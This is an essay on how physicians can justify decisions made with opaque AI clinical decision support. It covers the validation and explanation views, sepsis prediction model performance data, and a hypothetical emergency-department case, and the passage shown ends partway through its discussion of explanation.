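# Justifying Medical Decisions Made with AI Clinical Decision Support

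## What a physician has to justify, and how an opaque model enters the decision

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations for diagnosis or treatment. Older forms include warnings that two drugs interact, standard sets of orders for pneumonia, and links from a blood result to a reference page. Newer forms use AI models, which developers fit to large collections of past cases instead of writing out rule by rule. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that users cannot follow how the model gets from the patient's data to its output.

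Physicians have to justify their decisions whatever tools they use, so a physician who relies on an opaque model has to defend a decision whose basis she can only partly inspect. Doctors, philosophers and lawyers disagree about what would make such a defence good, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a physician has to justify when she uses no AI.

### What a reasoned account contains

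Suppose a 50-year-old man comes to a clinic with a swollen, tender calf two days after a long flight. The physician suspects a clot in a deep vein and orders an ultrasound. The scan shows one, and she prescribes a drug that stops it from growing.

If someone asks her why, she will probably begin with her findings: the swelling, the tenderness and the flight. She will add the relevant negatives, the signs she looked for and did not find. One is breathlessness, which could have meant that part of the clot had travelled to the lungs. She then gives her differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could produce these findings, and explains why she put a clot ahead of a torn muscle or a skin infection. She cites evidence that ultrasound picks up most clots of this kind and that trials support the drug. She also mentions that she considered waiting a few days but rejected that option, and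 that the patient preferred tablets to injections and accepted some extra risk of bleeding.

A reasoned account is the physician's statement of the findings, inferences, evidence, alternatives and patient preferences that support a decision. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, expects nearly all of this. Under its *Good medical practice* (2023), doctors must take account of the patient's history, symptoms and values, examine the patient where necessary, and propose treatment based on the best available evidence. They should also be willing to explain why they offer some options and not others. The account may admit doubt, and the GMC wants patients to hear about uncertainty in the diagnosis and the option of doing nothing.

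Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, also advises them in *Medical records* to write down the differential diagnosis and the relevant negatives at a first visit. But listing the alternatives doesn't explain why the doctor rejected them. *Epistemic conflict in neurodevelopmental assessment* (2026), a study of requests for second opinions, argues that an assessor who thinks anxiety or trauma is the more likely explanation should say in the diagnostic report why it accounts better for the patient's difficulties. This step from findings to conclusion is the easiest part of the account to leave out, and the part an AI model is most likely to take over.

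### Who asks, and what they want to know

A patient wants to know what is wrong, what the options are and how each would affect her life. Many patients now also want to know whether software contributed to the answer. In *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, Kikuchi (2026) reports for the Pew Research Center that 72% of US adults call it extremely or very important that a provider tells them about any use of AI in their care. They do not necessarily object to its use. In *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, Thompson (2026) describes a West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 adults, 56% of whom were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions as long as their doctor could change or override them. Only 9% wanted AI to decide without a doctor's review. A doctor needs grounds to override a recommendation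 sensibly, so these patients are relying on her to have reasons of her own. If a patient comes to harm, the GMC tells doctors to explain fully and promptly what happened.

A colleague who takes over the patient needs to know how certain the diagnosis is and what would overturn it. In *Exploring reasoning mechanisms in ward rounds*, an intern told researchers, in effect, that the diagnosis mattered less than the team's reasons for reaching it. Teams in that study often recorded which diagnoses they had excluded and why. This is sensible, because a night doctor who reads "no clot in the lungs" will act differently if she knows the note is based on a scan than if she knows it is based on someone's impression.

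A medical board licenses physicians and can restrict or revoke their licences, so its concern is whether a physician is safe to keep practising. In the UK this board is the GMC, and *Good medical practice* lists what it weighs when someone raises a concern: how serious the departure from professional standards was, the context (such as faults in workplace systems or the doctor's inexperience), and how the doctor responded, including any sign of insight. A physician who can explain how she made a mistake probably does better on the last of these than one who can only say that she followed the computer's recommendation.

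A court in a negligence case asks whether the physician met the standard of care, the level of skill and diligence the law expects of a competent physician in the circumstances, and whether a failure to meet it caused the harm. Lawyers reconstruct the decision largely from the notes, which Medical Protection describes as a window on the clinician's judgment at the time. Software changes what those notes contain. In *How decontextualised risk information affects clinicians' understanding of risk and uncertainty* (2025), a British general practitioner discussed NEWS2, a public scoring scheme that adds up points for abnormal vital signs. He said his patient might turn out to have sepsis whether or not the notes included a score of five, but anyone who later read a recorded five would comment on it, so the score gave him one more thing to justify.

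### Explanation and justification

The question "why did you do that?" can be about what moved a person to act or about what made the act right. In *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, Savulescu and colleagues (2024) apply this old distinction to medical software. They call the first kind of reason explanatory or motivating, and the second normative or justificatory.

The physician treating the patient with the swollen calf might have ordered the ultrasound because a colleague had missed a clot the week before and she was still rattled. That would explain the order, but the swelling, the flight and the accuracy of the test are what justify it. Conversely, a physician can reason carefully, with good motives, and still order the wrong test.

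In AI, an explanation describes why the model produced a given output, and a justification is the set of reasons that make a decision right, whatever caused it. Even if a developer could show that a skin-image model flagged a mole because of its ragged border, whether to remove the mole would still depend on how often such moles are cancerous, how often the model gets them wrong, and how the patient feels about a scar.

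Savulescu and colleagues conclude that justification matters most and that it does not require explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for years without understanding how it helped, and were justified by clinical trials. They add that people ask whether someone used a hammer well, not how the hammer works. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) discuss a weakness in the aspirin comparison in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data, so last year's trial may be weaker evidence about this year's software than it would be about a pill. How an algorithm works also depends on the people who build it, while how aspirin works is a fact of nature, so it at least makes sense to demand that the makers build an algorithm differently.

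The physician's own motives still matter under this distinction. When she gives reasons for a decision, she normally claims both that they support it and that she acted on them. Boards and courts care about the second claim because they are judging a person. A good reason she discovers a month later may show that the decision was right, but it is little evidence that she made it well.

Physicians' accounts of their own reasoning are also imperfect. *Quantitative Analysis of Diagnostic Reasoning Using Initial Electronic Medical Records* (2025) notes that diagnostic reasoning becomes automatic with experience and that clinicians grow less conscious of it. An experienced physician who writes up a case is therefore partly reconstructing her reasoning. Ibrahim and Hudson (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, concede this but argue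 that other people can still question a physician, hear her testimony and test it against the context, and that some software allows nothing comparable.

### Three kinds of tool and what is opaque in each

A risk score is a number that estimates a patient's chance of an event like sepsis or kidney failure. Software computes it from data in the patient's record, such as age, vital signs, blood results and past diagnoses. The physician sees the score and perhaps a list of the inputs, but usually not how much each input affected the score.

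The physician may also not know what the number measures. Pierce and colleagues give the example of acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function that ranges from fairly benign to fatal. A review of models that predict it found 44 different definitions of the condition. Most of the models were described as following one widely accepted international definition, but most interpretations of that definition left out urine output, its most powerful prognostic sign. Even "patient weight" could mean a measured, an estimated or an ideal weight. A physician who reads "high risk of acute kidney injury" on her screen may have no way of knowing which condition the model has predicted, and therefore what to do about it. Savulescu and colleagues describe an algorithm, used to select patients for extra care, that treated past medical spending as a measure of medical need, so "low risk" partly meant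 low spending. Black patients used fewer services even when they had insurance, so the algorithm underestimated how much care they needed.

An image classifier takes a picture, such as an X-ray, a tissue slide or a photograph of a mole, and returns a label or a probability. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass the pixel values through many layers of arithmetic with settings learned from labelled pictures. The steps in that arithmetic need not correspond to anything a dermatologist would recognise, such as an irregular border. Developers can add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the output. A common one is a heat map that colours the regions of the picture that mattered most.

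With a classifier, the physician can at least look at the same picture herself, but she cannot tell from it whether the developers trained the classifier on patients like hers. Savulescu and colleagues report that, for the model underlying Google's skin app DermAssist, 46 of 16,530 training samples came from people with the darkest skin type. The same was true of 1 of the 4,146 samples used for validation, which means testing a model on patients it was not built on. Those numbers would matter a great deal to a physician with a dark-skinned patient, and she could use them without understanding neural networks.

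A language-model assistant takes a typed question or case description and answers in prose. It can name a likely diagnosis, give reasons and cite studies, so its answer looks much like a physician's written reasoning. The model's opacity is easier to miss here because the answer includes reasons. But the model generates those reasons just as it generates the diagnosis, and the reader cannot tell from the text whether they describe what actually determined the diagnosis. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually determined the model's output.

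A model's stated reasons can also include false claims about the patient. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media* (2026), on software for middle-ear disease, proposes that reviewers count an invented symptom or a hearing loss that nobody measured as an error, even when the diagnosis is correct. This is a good rule because a physician who copies the invented symptom into her own account makes that account worse.

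Medical AI models are commonly opaque for two reasons, complexity and trade secrecy, which call for different remedies. Even if a developer published every parameter of a large neural network, no physician or engineer could trace a single diagnosis through it. A score built from eight variables might fit on an index card, but the hospital may never see it because the vendor treats it as property. A contract, a regulator or a court order can make the vendor disclose how a model works, but disclosure wouldn't make a large neural network easier to follow. Developers can sometimes avoid that problem by choosing a simpler model.

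Ibrahim and Hudson draw a different distinction, between epistemic limitation and structural opacity. Epistemic limitation has always been part of medicine. Doctors often do not know why a patient got worse, but they can keep investigating by rereading the notes, repeating a test, or asking the colleague who was there. Structural opacity is a property of a system whose design rules out a meaningful explanation. Ibrahim and Hudson describe it as intrinsic to the system's architecture, which fits complexity well but secrecy less well, since a vendor who refuses to disclose a formula could later decide to disclose it.

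How many physicians use such tools depends on what counts as use. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 and announced, in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, that over 80% of physicians now use AI professionally. But in the full results, the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the 81% covers "awareness or use". It includes 72% who had brought at least one of 17 listed uses into their practice and 9% who were uncertain which uses their practice offered. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. Thompson reports a figure of 89% from the West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 clinicians, which counted any use of AI for work in the past year. One clinician in five had received formal training.

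Usage logs give firmer evidence about one product, OpenEvidence, which uses AI to answer clinicians' questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, from October 2026, describes an analysis of some 270 million queries to the platform. Its monthly users, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of queries, and diagnosis for 13.9%. Physicians often asked about fields other than their own, where they are least likely to notice that a fluent answer is wrong; about 70% of surgeons' queries concerned non-surgical topics. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*.

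### A constructed case of sepsis

Ibrahim and Hudson built their paper around a single hypothetical case. They meant it to be clinically plausible, and they based the failures in it on documented limitations of widely used sepsis prediction models. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and treatment works best when it starts early.

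A 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department feeling generally unwell, lethargic and mildly confused. Her vital signs are abnormal but do not quite meet the conventional thresholds for escalating care. The department's AI triage system, trained on past electronic health records, classifies her as at low risk of deteriorating from sepsis. Staff delay a senior doctor's review and see patients with more urgent scores first. Several hours later she deteriorates rapidly and goes into septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low.

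A later review finds that she had long been taking a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart. Infection tends to raise heart rate, which the model weighted heavily, but the drug had masked this warning sign. The investigating clinicians still cannot determine why the system discounted her confusion or how particular variables contributed to the low score. The vendor cites proprietary constraints and declines to disclose the model's architecture or weights.

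Ibrahim and Hudson use the case to argue that opacity can prevent doctors from meeting their duty of candour, the duty to be open with patients after harm. The case also shows how a low score can cause harm in a busy department through automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, either by following bad advice or by missing what the system did not flag. Here the system flagged nothing, and nobody investigated further.

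Ibrahim and Hudson tell their readers that the model weighted heart rate heavily, but the vendor refuses to give clinicians this kind of information, so the people in the case could only have guessed it. The guess would not have been hard, because physicians know that beta-blockers hide a fast pulse, and the patient's prescription was presumably in her record. Her confusion was also a reason for concern, and recognizing it did not require access to the model either. NEWS2 gives three points for new confusion alone, which is enough to call for an urgent review on a hospital ward, so the story is plausible only if the staff thought hers too slight or too long-standing to count.

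The woman's family might ask the physician on duty why nobody senior saw her sooner. He might say that the hospital had tested the system and that its low scores were usually right. He might try to explain this particular score and find that he could not. He might describe what he found when he examined her, if he did examine her, or he might say that the hospital had bought a tool and never told him what the tool left out. These answers rest on different grounds, and some of them may not have been available to him when he let the review wait. What could he have said then, and on what grounds?

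## The view that a validated model needs no explanation

On one view, the physician on duty can answer the woman's family by pointing to the hospital's tests of the system, and need not explain how the model produced her score. Sune Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View. According to this view, if an opaque device "has been validated according to the standards" that medicine applies to the safety and reliability of drugs and devices, then "a clinician is justified in using its output in decision-making".

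On this view, validation is enough to justify using a model's output, though explanations can still be useful. A clinician uses an output by treating it as one premise in reasoning about what to do, so she need not follow it. The rival Explanation View holds that she must also be told why the model produced that particular output. The two views therefore disagree only about validated models whose individual outputs nobody can explain.

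### The argument from drugs

The usual argument for the Validation View compares models with medicines. It has four premises:

1. Physicians are justified in prescribing some drugs even though nobody knows how they work.
2. Their justification is the evidence from good trials that the drugs help patients.
3. Researchers can test an opaque model to the same standard.
4. Once a model has passed such tests, no further difference between models and drugs makes an explanation necessary.

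It follows that a physician is justified in using the output of an opaque model that has passed.

The first premise is hard to deny. Aspirin is the standard example, and *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) quotes a defender of opaque models who adds paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery. The review covers 34 publications and finds no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable. It names the philosopher Alex John London as the figurehead of the side that puts accuracy first.

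In his 2019 essay on accuracy and explainability, London supports the second premise by arguing that medicine knows little about the causes of many diseases, so the results of careful testing are often more trustworthy than the theories that are supposed to explain them. For example, breast cancer surgeons for decades removed as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well. The surgeons had trusted a wrong explanation, and a physician who demands a plausible explanation from a model could make the same mistake.

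In a 2021 paper that Holm quotes, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam describe what the third premise would require in practice. They want developers to validate a system on as many distinct populations as possible, and to show that patients' outcomes improve and that marginalised groups do not suffer disproportionate harm. This standard is far higher than accuracy on old records, and many models that hospitals describe as validated would not meet it.

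Some critics reject the fourth premise because they think patients have a claim to the reasons for the model's output, which is the basis of the next view. But the third premise and the idea of reliability it depends on also need testing.

### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is the philosophical thesis that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right, whether or not the believer can describe the process. For example, people trust their eyesight without knowing much about the retina. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply a version of this thesis, called computational reliabilism, to medical AI. They imagine a program called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the program is reliable, staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right, even though none of them could follow the calculation.

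Durán and Jongsma borrow four indicators of a program's reliability from earlier work on computer simulations. The first is verification and validation, in which developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data. The second is robustness analysis, which checks whether a result depends on some arbitrary feature of the model. The third is the record of successful and failed uses, and the fourth is the judgment of experts. Durán and Jongsma give most attention to experts, because doctors remain the final authority on most medical decisions.

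Durán and Jongsma also argue that an explanation alone cannot give a physician reason to trust a program. Suppose a second program draws a heat map to show how the first one works. The physician cannot follow the second program either, so she now needs a reason to trust it too. This is a good argument against relying on a heat map alone, though they do not hold to it consistently. They introduce computational reliabilism as a theory that does not require transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

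The larger problem is that their standard of reliability is vague. Formally, a reliable system's next results must be more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has so far been lucky. Informally, the system must yield trustworthy results "most of the time". A physician cannot learn from either version how often the system is wrong, or whether its errors are false positives or false negatives. If 7% of patients have sepsis, a program that declares every patient free of sepsis is useless even though it is right 93% of the time.

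### What a low score from the Epic sepsis model was worth

Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the patient's record, so it was opaque mainly because Epic treated its details as a trade secret. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic had developed and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

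Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model flagged 843 of these and missed 1,709, so its sensitivity, the share of stays with sepsis that it flagged, was 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays altogether, so 6,128 of the 35,903 stays without sepsis had false alarms. Its specificity, the share of stays without sepsis that it did not flag, was therefore 83%.

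A physician looking at a score needs to know something else, namely how likely sepsis is given that score. Before anyone looked at the model, the probability was 2,552 in 38,455, or 6.6%. Among flagged patients it was 843 in 6,971, or 12.1%. Among unflagged patients it was 1,709 in 31,484, or 5.4%. (Starting from a rounded 7% gives about 13% and 5.7%.)

A low score thus lowered the probability of sepsis from 6.6% to 5.4%, which gave a doctor at this hospital almost no new information. The doctor could truthfully have said that the model's low scores were usually right, since about 95% of unflagged patients did not have sepsis, but the same was true of about 93% of all patients.

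The same figures can be used to calculate how much a low score should reassure a doctor who is already worried. Under Bayes' rule, he multiplies the odds of sepsis by the share of septic patients the model misses, divided by the share of other patients it correctly does not flag. Here that is 0.67 divided by 0.83, or about 0.81. If he thought there was a 30% chance that the confused woman had sepsis, a low score should have lowered his estimate to about 26%. The drop should probably have been even smaller, because the model used vital signs that he had already taken into account.

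Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and clinically less meaningful. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic also replied that a higher alert threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold reduces false alarms, but it leaves more septic patients below it, which doesn't help someone who wants to rely on a low score.

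Results varied widely in later tests of the first version. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found a sensitivity of 14.7% in two county emergency departments. Researchers often summarise such models by the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing at random would score 0.5. Wong, Otles and colleagues found 0.63, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests.

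Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures from Epic in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, setting the alert threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of septic patients. The last column of the table below is calculated from the published rates.

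| Version and site | Sepsis among all patients tested | Sepsis after a flag | Sepsis after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan | 6.6% | 12% | 5.4% |
| Version 2, Michigan | 4.1% | 13% | 2.0% |
| Version 2, Oregon | 6.4% | 26% | 3.0% |
| Version 2, Emory | 3.5% | 25% | 1.5% |
| Version 2, MetroHealth | 1.8% | 20% | 0.8% |

The first row uses a different definition of sepsis, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. But Wong, Currey and colleagues also ran both versions on the same patients, and the new version did better at every site. A low score from the new version roughly halves the probability of sepsis, so the physician's 30% suspicion would fall to between 15% and 17%. That is useful evidence, but few doctors would send a confused patient to the back of the queue when the chance of sepsis is still 15%.

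### Is an accuracy study like a drug trial?

A drug trial compares patients who receive the drug with patients who do not, and counts how many in each group recover or die. An accuracy study compares a model's outputs with the correct diagnoses. A model can do well in an accuracy study without helping any patients, because a patient's outcome depends on how people use the output.

This gap was large for the first Epic model. It used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it could flag sepsis that a doctor had already begun to treat. Of the 843 septic patients it flagged at Michigan, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, and they had the most to gain from an alert. Staff would have received alerts on about 38 hospital stays for each of these patients. In the two emergency departments that Ostermayer and colleagues studied, the median lead time was zero minutes.

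Accuracy studies can also overstate a model's accuracy. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had eventually taken cultures and given antibiotics. If clinicians never treated a patient's sepsis because her score was low, the study would therefore count that score as correct. Such missed cases are the errors that should most worry a physician who relies on low scores.

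A defender can answer that doctors use many blood tests and scans on evidence of accuracy alone, and that a diagnostic model is more like a blood test than a drug. This argument is much stronger for an image classifier that a radiologist consults alongside the image than for a triage score that determines who sees a doctor first, because the triage score acts as an intervention, and people may respond to it quite differently than to a laboratory result.

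The better reply is to accept the objection and demand the right trials. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam already ask for evidence that outcomes improve. Savulescu and colleagues, in *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, add that a trial should test the software together with the people who use it, since the result depends on both. They admit this is difficult, because researchers cannot easily predict how people will use a system and because AI changes faster than drugs. But such trials can be done. Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a randomised evaluation, published in 2022, of a sepsis warning system intended to get antibiotics to emergency patients sooner.

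That evaluation concerned the speed of treatment, which is closer than accuracy to what patients care about but is not the same as survival. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their own study to measure deaths, and they call for research that does. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025), a review of AI in sepsis care, describes the clinical impact of early warning models as still largely uncertain. Hospitals that use the second Epic version have fairly good evidence that it predicts sepsis, but they cannot yet claim, based on the 2026 study, that it saves lives. If validation has to match the standard for drugs, the model has not met it.

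### Does validation at one hospital hold at another?

A model depends on how a hospital measures and records things, whereas a drug's chemistry is much the same everywhere. Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic who argues that drug trial results usually carry over to ordinary practice, but that results for machine learning models often do not, even between two hospitals in the same city. The critic gives the example of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training. At a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because they were taken in poor lighting.

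The second Epic model varied in the same way, even though each of the four health systems had adjusted it to local patients. Catching 60% of septic patients required an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a patient with a score of 25 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. The model did better at sites where more patients arrived with sepsis already developing, and worse at the large referral centres, where sepsis more often began during a complicated stay.

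Laboratory routines also affected which patients the study covered. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet. At Michigan, 30% of septic encounters were excluded from the study because the patient met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. A physician may therefore see a score for a newly arrived patient without any evidence about what it means.

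Supporters of the Validation View can accept all of this. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. Blackman and Veerapen reply that when a model performs worse in a new setting, the fault is in the model or its training data, and open development practices can reveal it. They argue that explaining individual outputs would not fix the fault, since a wrong answer can come with a rational-looking explanation. On this view, the remedy is more validation in the hospital that will use the model, which Wong, Currey and colleagues also recommend. A model that changes afterwards needs testing again.

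I think this reply succeeds, but it makes the view more demanding. Validation then holds only for a particular version of a model, at a particular threshold, in a particular hospital. Most physicians cannot establish by themselves that it holds for the model they use.

### Does the average hold for this patient?

A hospital may correctly establish that its model catches 60% of septic patients, but that figure is an average. If one in seven septic patients takes a beta-blocker, the model could catch only 30% of those who take one and 65% of the rest, and still average 60%. A physician treating a patient on a beta-blocker needs the 30% figure, which the hospital may never have calculated.

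Researchers often test subgroups. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the second Epic model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences except those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. This is reassuring, but the comparison did not cover patients whose medication hides a fast pulse. Researchers also cannot keep dividing patients until a group matches the patient being treated. Savulescu and colleagues point out that performance becomes less reliable as groups get smaller, because the model has fewer people to learn from. Having fewer people also makes its performance harder to measure.

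Drug trials have this problem too, since participants often differ from the patients in a clinic, yet physicians still prescribe the drugs. One critic whom Blackman and Veerapen quote thinks opaque models are different. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient led her to choose it, and would hold back if the trials had included few people of that patient's age or ethnicity. With an opaque model, she does not know which facts influenced its output.

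Blackman and Veerapen answer that a clinician can make the same comparison for a model by checking her patient against the people in its training data. They are right that she doesn't need an explanation of the output to do this. For example, if she knows that DermAssist's training pictures included almost no very dark skin, she can tell that a patient with very dark skin differs from most of the people in them.

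Their answer works less well for the woman in the emergency department. Patients on beta-blockers were probably common in the training data, so a comparison of populations would not have revealed a problem. The physician needed to know that the model relied heavily on heart rate. A vendor could disclose this general fact about the model without explaining any single score. Defenders of the Validation View can ask for such facts as part of good validation, but they then have to concede that the model's test results alone were not enough to use the score safely.

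### What the physician can say about one patient

A physician can be justified in believing a reliable algorithm's result without being justified in acting on it, as Durán and Jongsma argue. In their example, a model predicts sepsis in premature babies. Doctors who accept its prediction of a raised risk can still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would wait for the first symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and some of these babies would never become ill.

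The physician on duty faced this kind of choice. Even if the woman's risk was 2%, he had to decide whether that was low enough to let a senior review wait. That depended on what else the senior doctor would have been doing and how much harm a delay could cause. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research associating each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality.

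If his hospital's system had performed as the second Epic version did at MetroHealth, he could tell the family that the hospital had tested it on its own patients, that fewer than one in a hundred unflagged patients had sepsis, and that it was known to miss four in ten patients with sepsis. He could add that the staff could not see everyone at once and had to prioritise. This is a respectable defence of a policy. A physician says much the same when a proven drug fails, explaining that the choice was right on the evidence but the patient was among those the drug did not help. Holm, who argues against the Validation View for decisions that doctors and patients share, accepts that validated accuracy alone may sometimes justify deferring to a model.

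If the system had performed like the first Epic version at Michigan, the same view would count against him, because a low score would have given him almost no reason to let her wait. With either version, he would have to say what he made of her confusion and her beta-blocker, since both were reasons to doubt that the hospital's average applied to her. If the family then asked why the computer had scored her so low, he could not tell them, but the Validation View would not require him to.

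## The view that clinicians and patients are owed the model's reasons

Some writers think that a physician must be able to tell the family why the computer scored the patient so low. Holm calls this the Explanation View. As he defines it, to be justified in using an opaque output, a clinician "must be offered a post hoc explanation" that enables her "to understand why the output was produced".

The explanation has to concern the individual output, not just how the software works in general. It is necessary but not sufficient, because a model that gives reasons still has to be tested. Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, argues that researchers should test the model on past cases and then in the clinic where staff will use it, and that physicians should also get an explanation that is incomplete but useful for the decision at hand.

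### Answering for the evidence

Holm starts from evidence-based medicine, the practice of combining the best available research with clinical expertise and the patient's values. A clinician has to judge how good the evidence is and whether it applies to her patient. She must answer for that judgment, so she needs to understand what she is relying on. Holm thinks a model's output without reasons doesn't give her that understanding.

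Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, give a more practical version of the argument. Even a well-validated system makes some random errors and some systematic ones, which affect patients who differ from the people in the training data. A clinician who can see which features drove an output can ask whether those features make medical sense for the patient. Amann and colleagues expect this to catch mainly the systematic errors. They admit that physicians will rarely have time to analyse in depth why they and the system disagree.

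In a much-cited example, a model built to predict which pneumonia patients would die learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatic patients in its data had died less often, but only because doctors had sent them to intensive care and treated them aggressively. In *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, Adams (2023) imagines a hospital that wants to use the model's predictions to decide whom to admit. If it followed them, it would send asthmatic patients home.

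Blackman and Veerapen reply to arguments of this kind that an explanation is unnecessary whether or not the clinician has other knowledge to set against the model's output. If she has such knowledge, she can weigh the output without an explanation and give the patient her own reasons. Without it, she could not assess an explanation anyway and would be relying on the model's track record.

This reply doesn't account for how often clinicians know enough to recognise a bad reason without knowing enough to work out the right answer. The physician in Adams's pneumonia story can't check the model's number because she doubts that she can estimate a patient's risk of dying, but she knows that asthma doesn't protect people from pneumonia, so she can check the model's reason. An explanation could help clinicians most in cases like this.

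Blackman and Veerapen also compare opaque models with clinical practice guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence, yet physicians use them responsibly by weighing them against everything else they know. This comparison is better than the common one with MRI scanners, which they reject because radiologists understand how the scanner works. But a good guideline labels the recommendations that rest on opinion, and a physician can ask the experts for their reasons.

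It is less clear that the clinician needs an explanation for every patient. Amann and colleagues distinguish first-level explainability, which covers how a system reaches its conclusions in general (for instance, which inputs matter most), from second-level explainability, which covers which features mattered for one prediction. Laboratory tests offer only the first, since chemists know which reactions produce a result but do not explain each patient's result separately. Amann and colleagues think the first level may be enough for some clinical uses, while riskier ones will regularly need the second.

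The asthma error and the sepsis model's heavy reliance on heart rate are both visible at the first level. Developers can often find such errors before any physician sees the software. Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that seemed to identify high-risk patients from their X-rays but had learned to recognise the X-ray machine the hospital used for its intensive care patients. Its performance collapsed elsewhere. These examples are good reasons to tell developers and clinicians how a model works in general, which is less than the Explanation View requires.

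An explanation of the individual output could still have a practical advantage. A busy physician may have read months ago that the model relies on heart rate, but may not connect this with one patient's beta-blocker. An on-screen note that her normal pulse had lowered the score might prompt him to make the connection, if the note was faithful to the model's reasoning and he read it.

### Mary's choice

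Holm's second argument concerns shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient discuss the best available evidence and the patient gets help working out what she wants. He takes his example, a patient called Mary, from Bjerring and Busch's *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*.

Bjerring and Busch imagine a patient, Mary, whose doctor uses a deep learning system to assess a very aggressive type of breast cancer and rank treatments for it. They suppose that the system is more accurate than any human expert, and argue that the doctor then has a duty to follow it, other things being equal, just as a general practitioner should defer to a specialist on how to read a scan. The system ranks the removal of both breasts far above chemotherapy and hormonal treatment. The doctor can describe every option and its side effects, but if Mary strongly prefers hormonal treatment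 and asks why it ranks so low, no one can tell her.

Bjerring and Busch conclude that Mary lacks crucial understanding and cannot make an informed decision. Holm agrees that the system's proven accuracy does not seem to justify deferring to it here. He adds that no output can settle what to do, because the decision also depends on values. A patient may refuse a treatment because it would end an activity she loves, or because of her religion. This is true, but it doesn't support the Explanation View, because the output in such a case lacks the patient's values, and she can supply these without knowing how the model works.

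Opponents of the Explanation View question whether Mary needs the model's reasons or only needs to know her options, their likely outcomes and how often the system is wrong. They point out that informed consent has never required patients to understand how a treatment works. Blackman and Veerapen add that patients regularly consent to treatment for conditions whose cause nobody knows. By one estimate they cite, as many as two in three patients have some symptom that their doctors cannot explain in biomedical terms.

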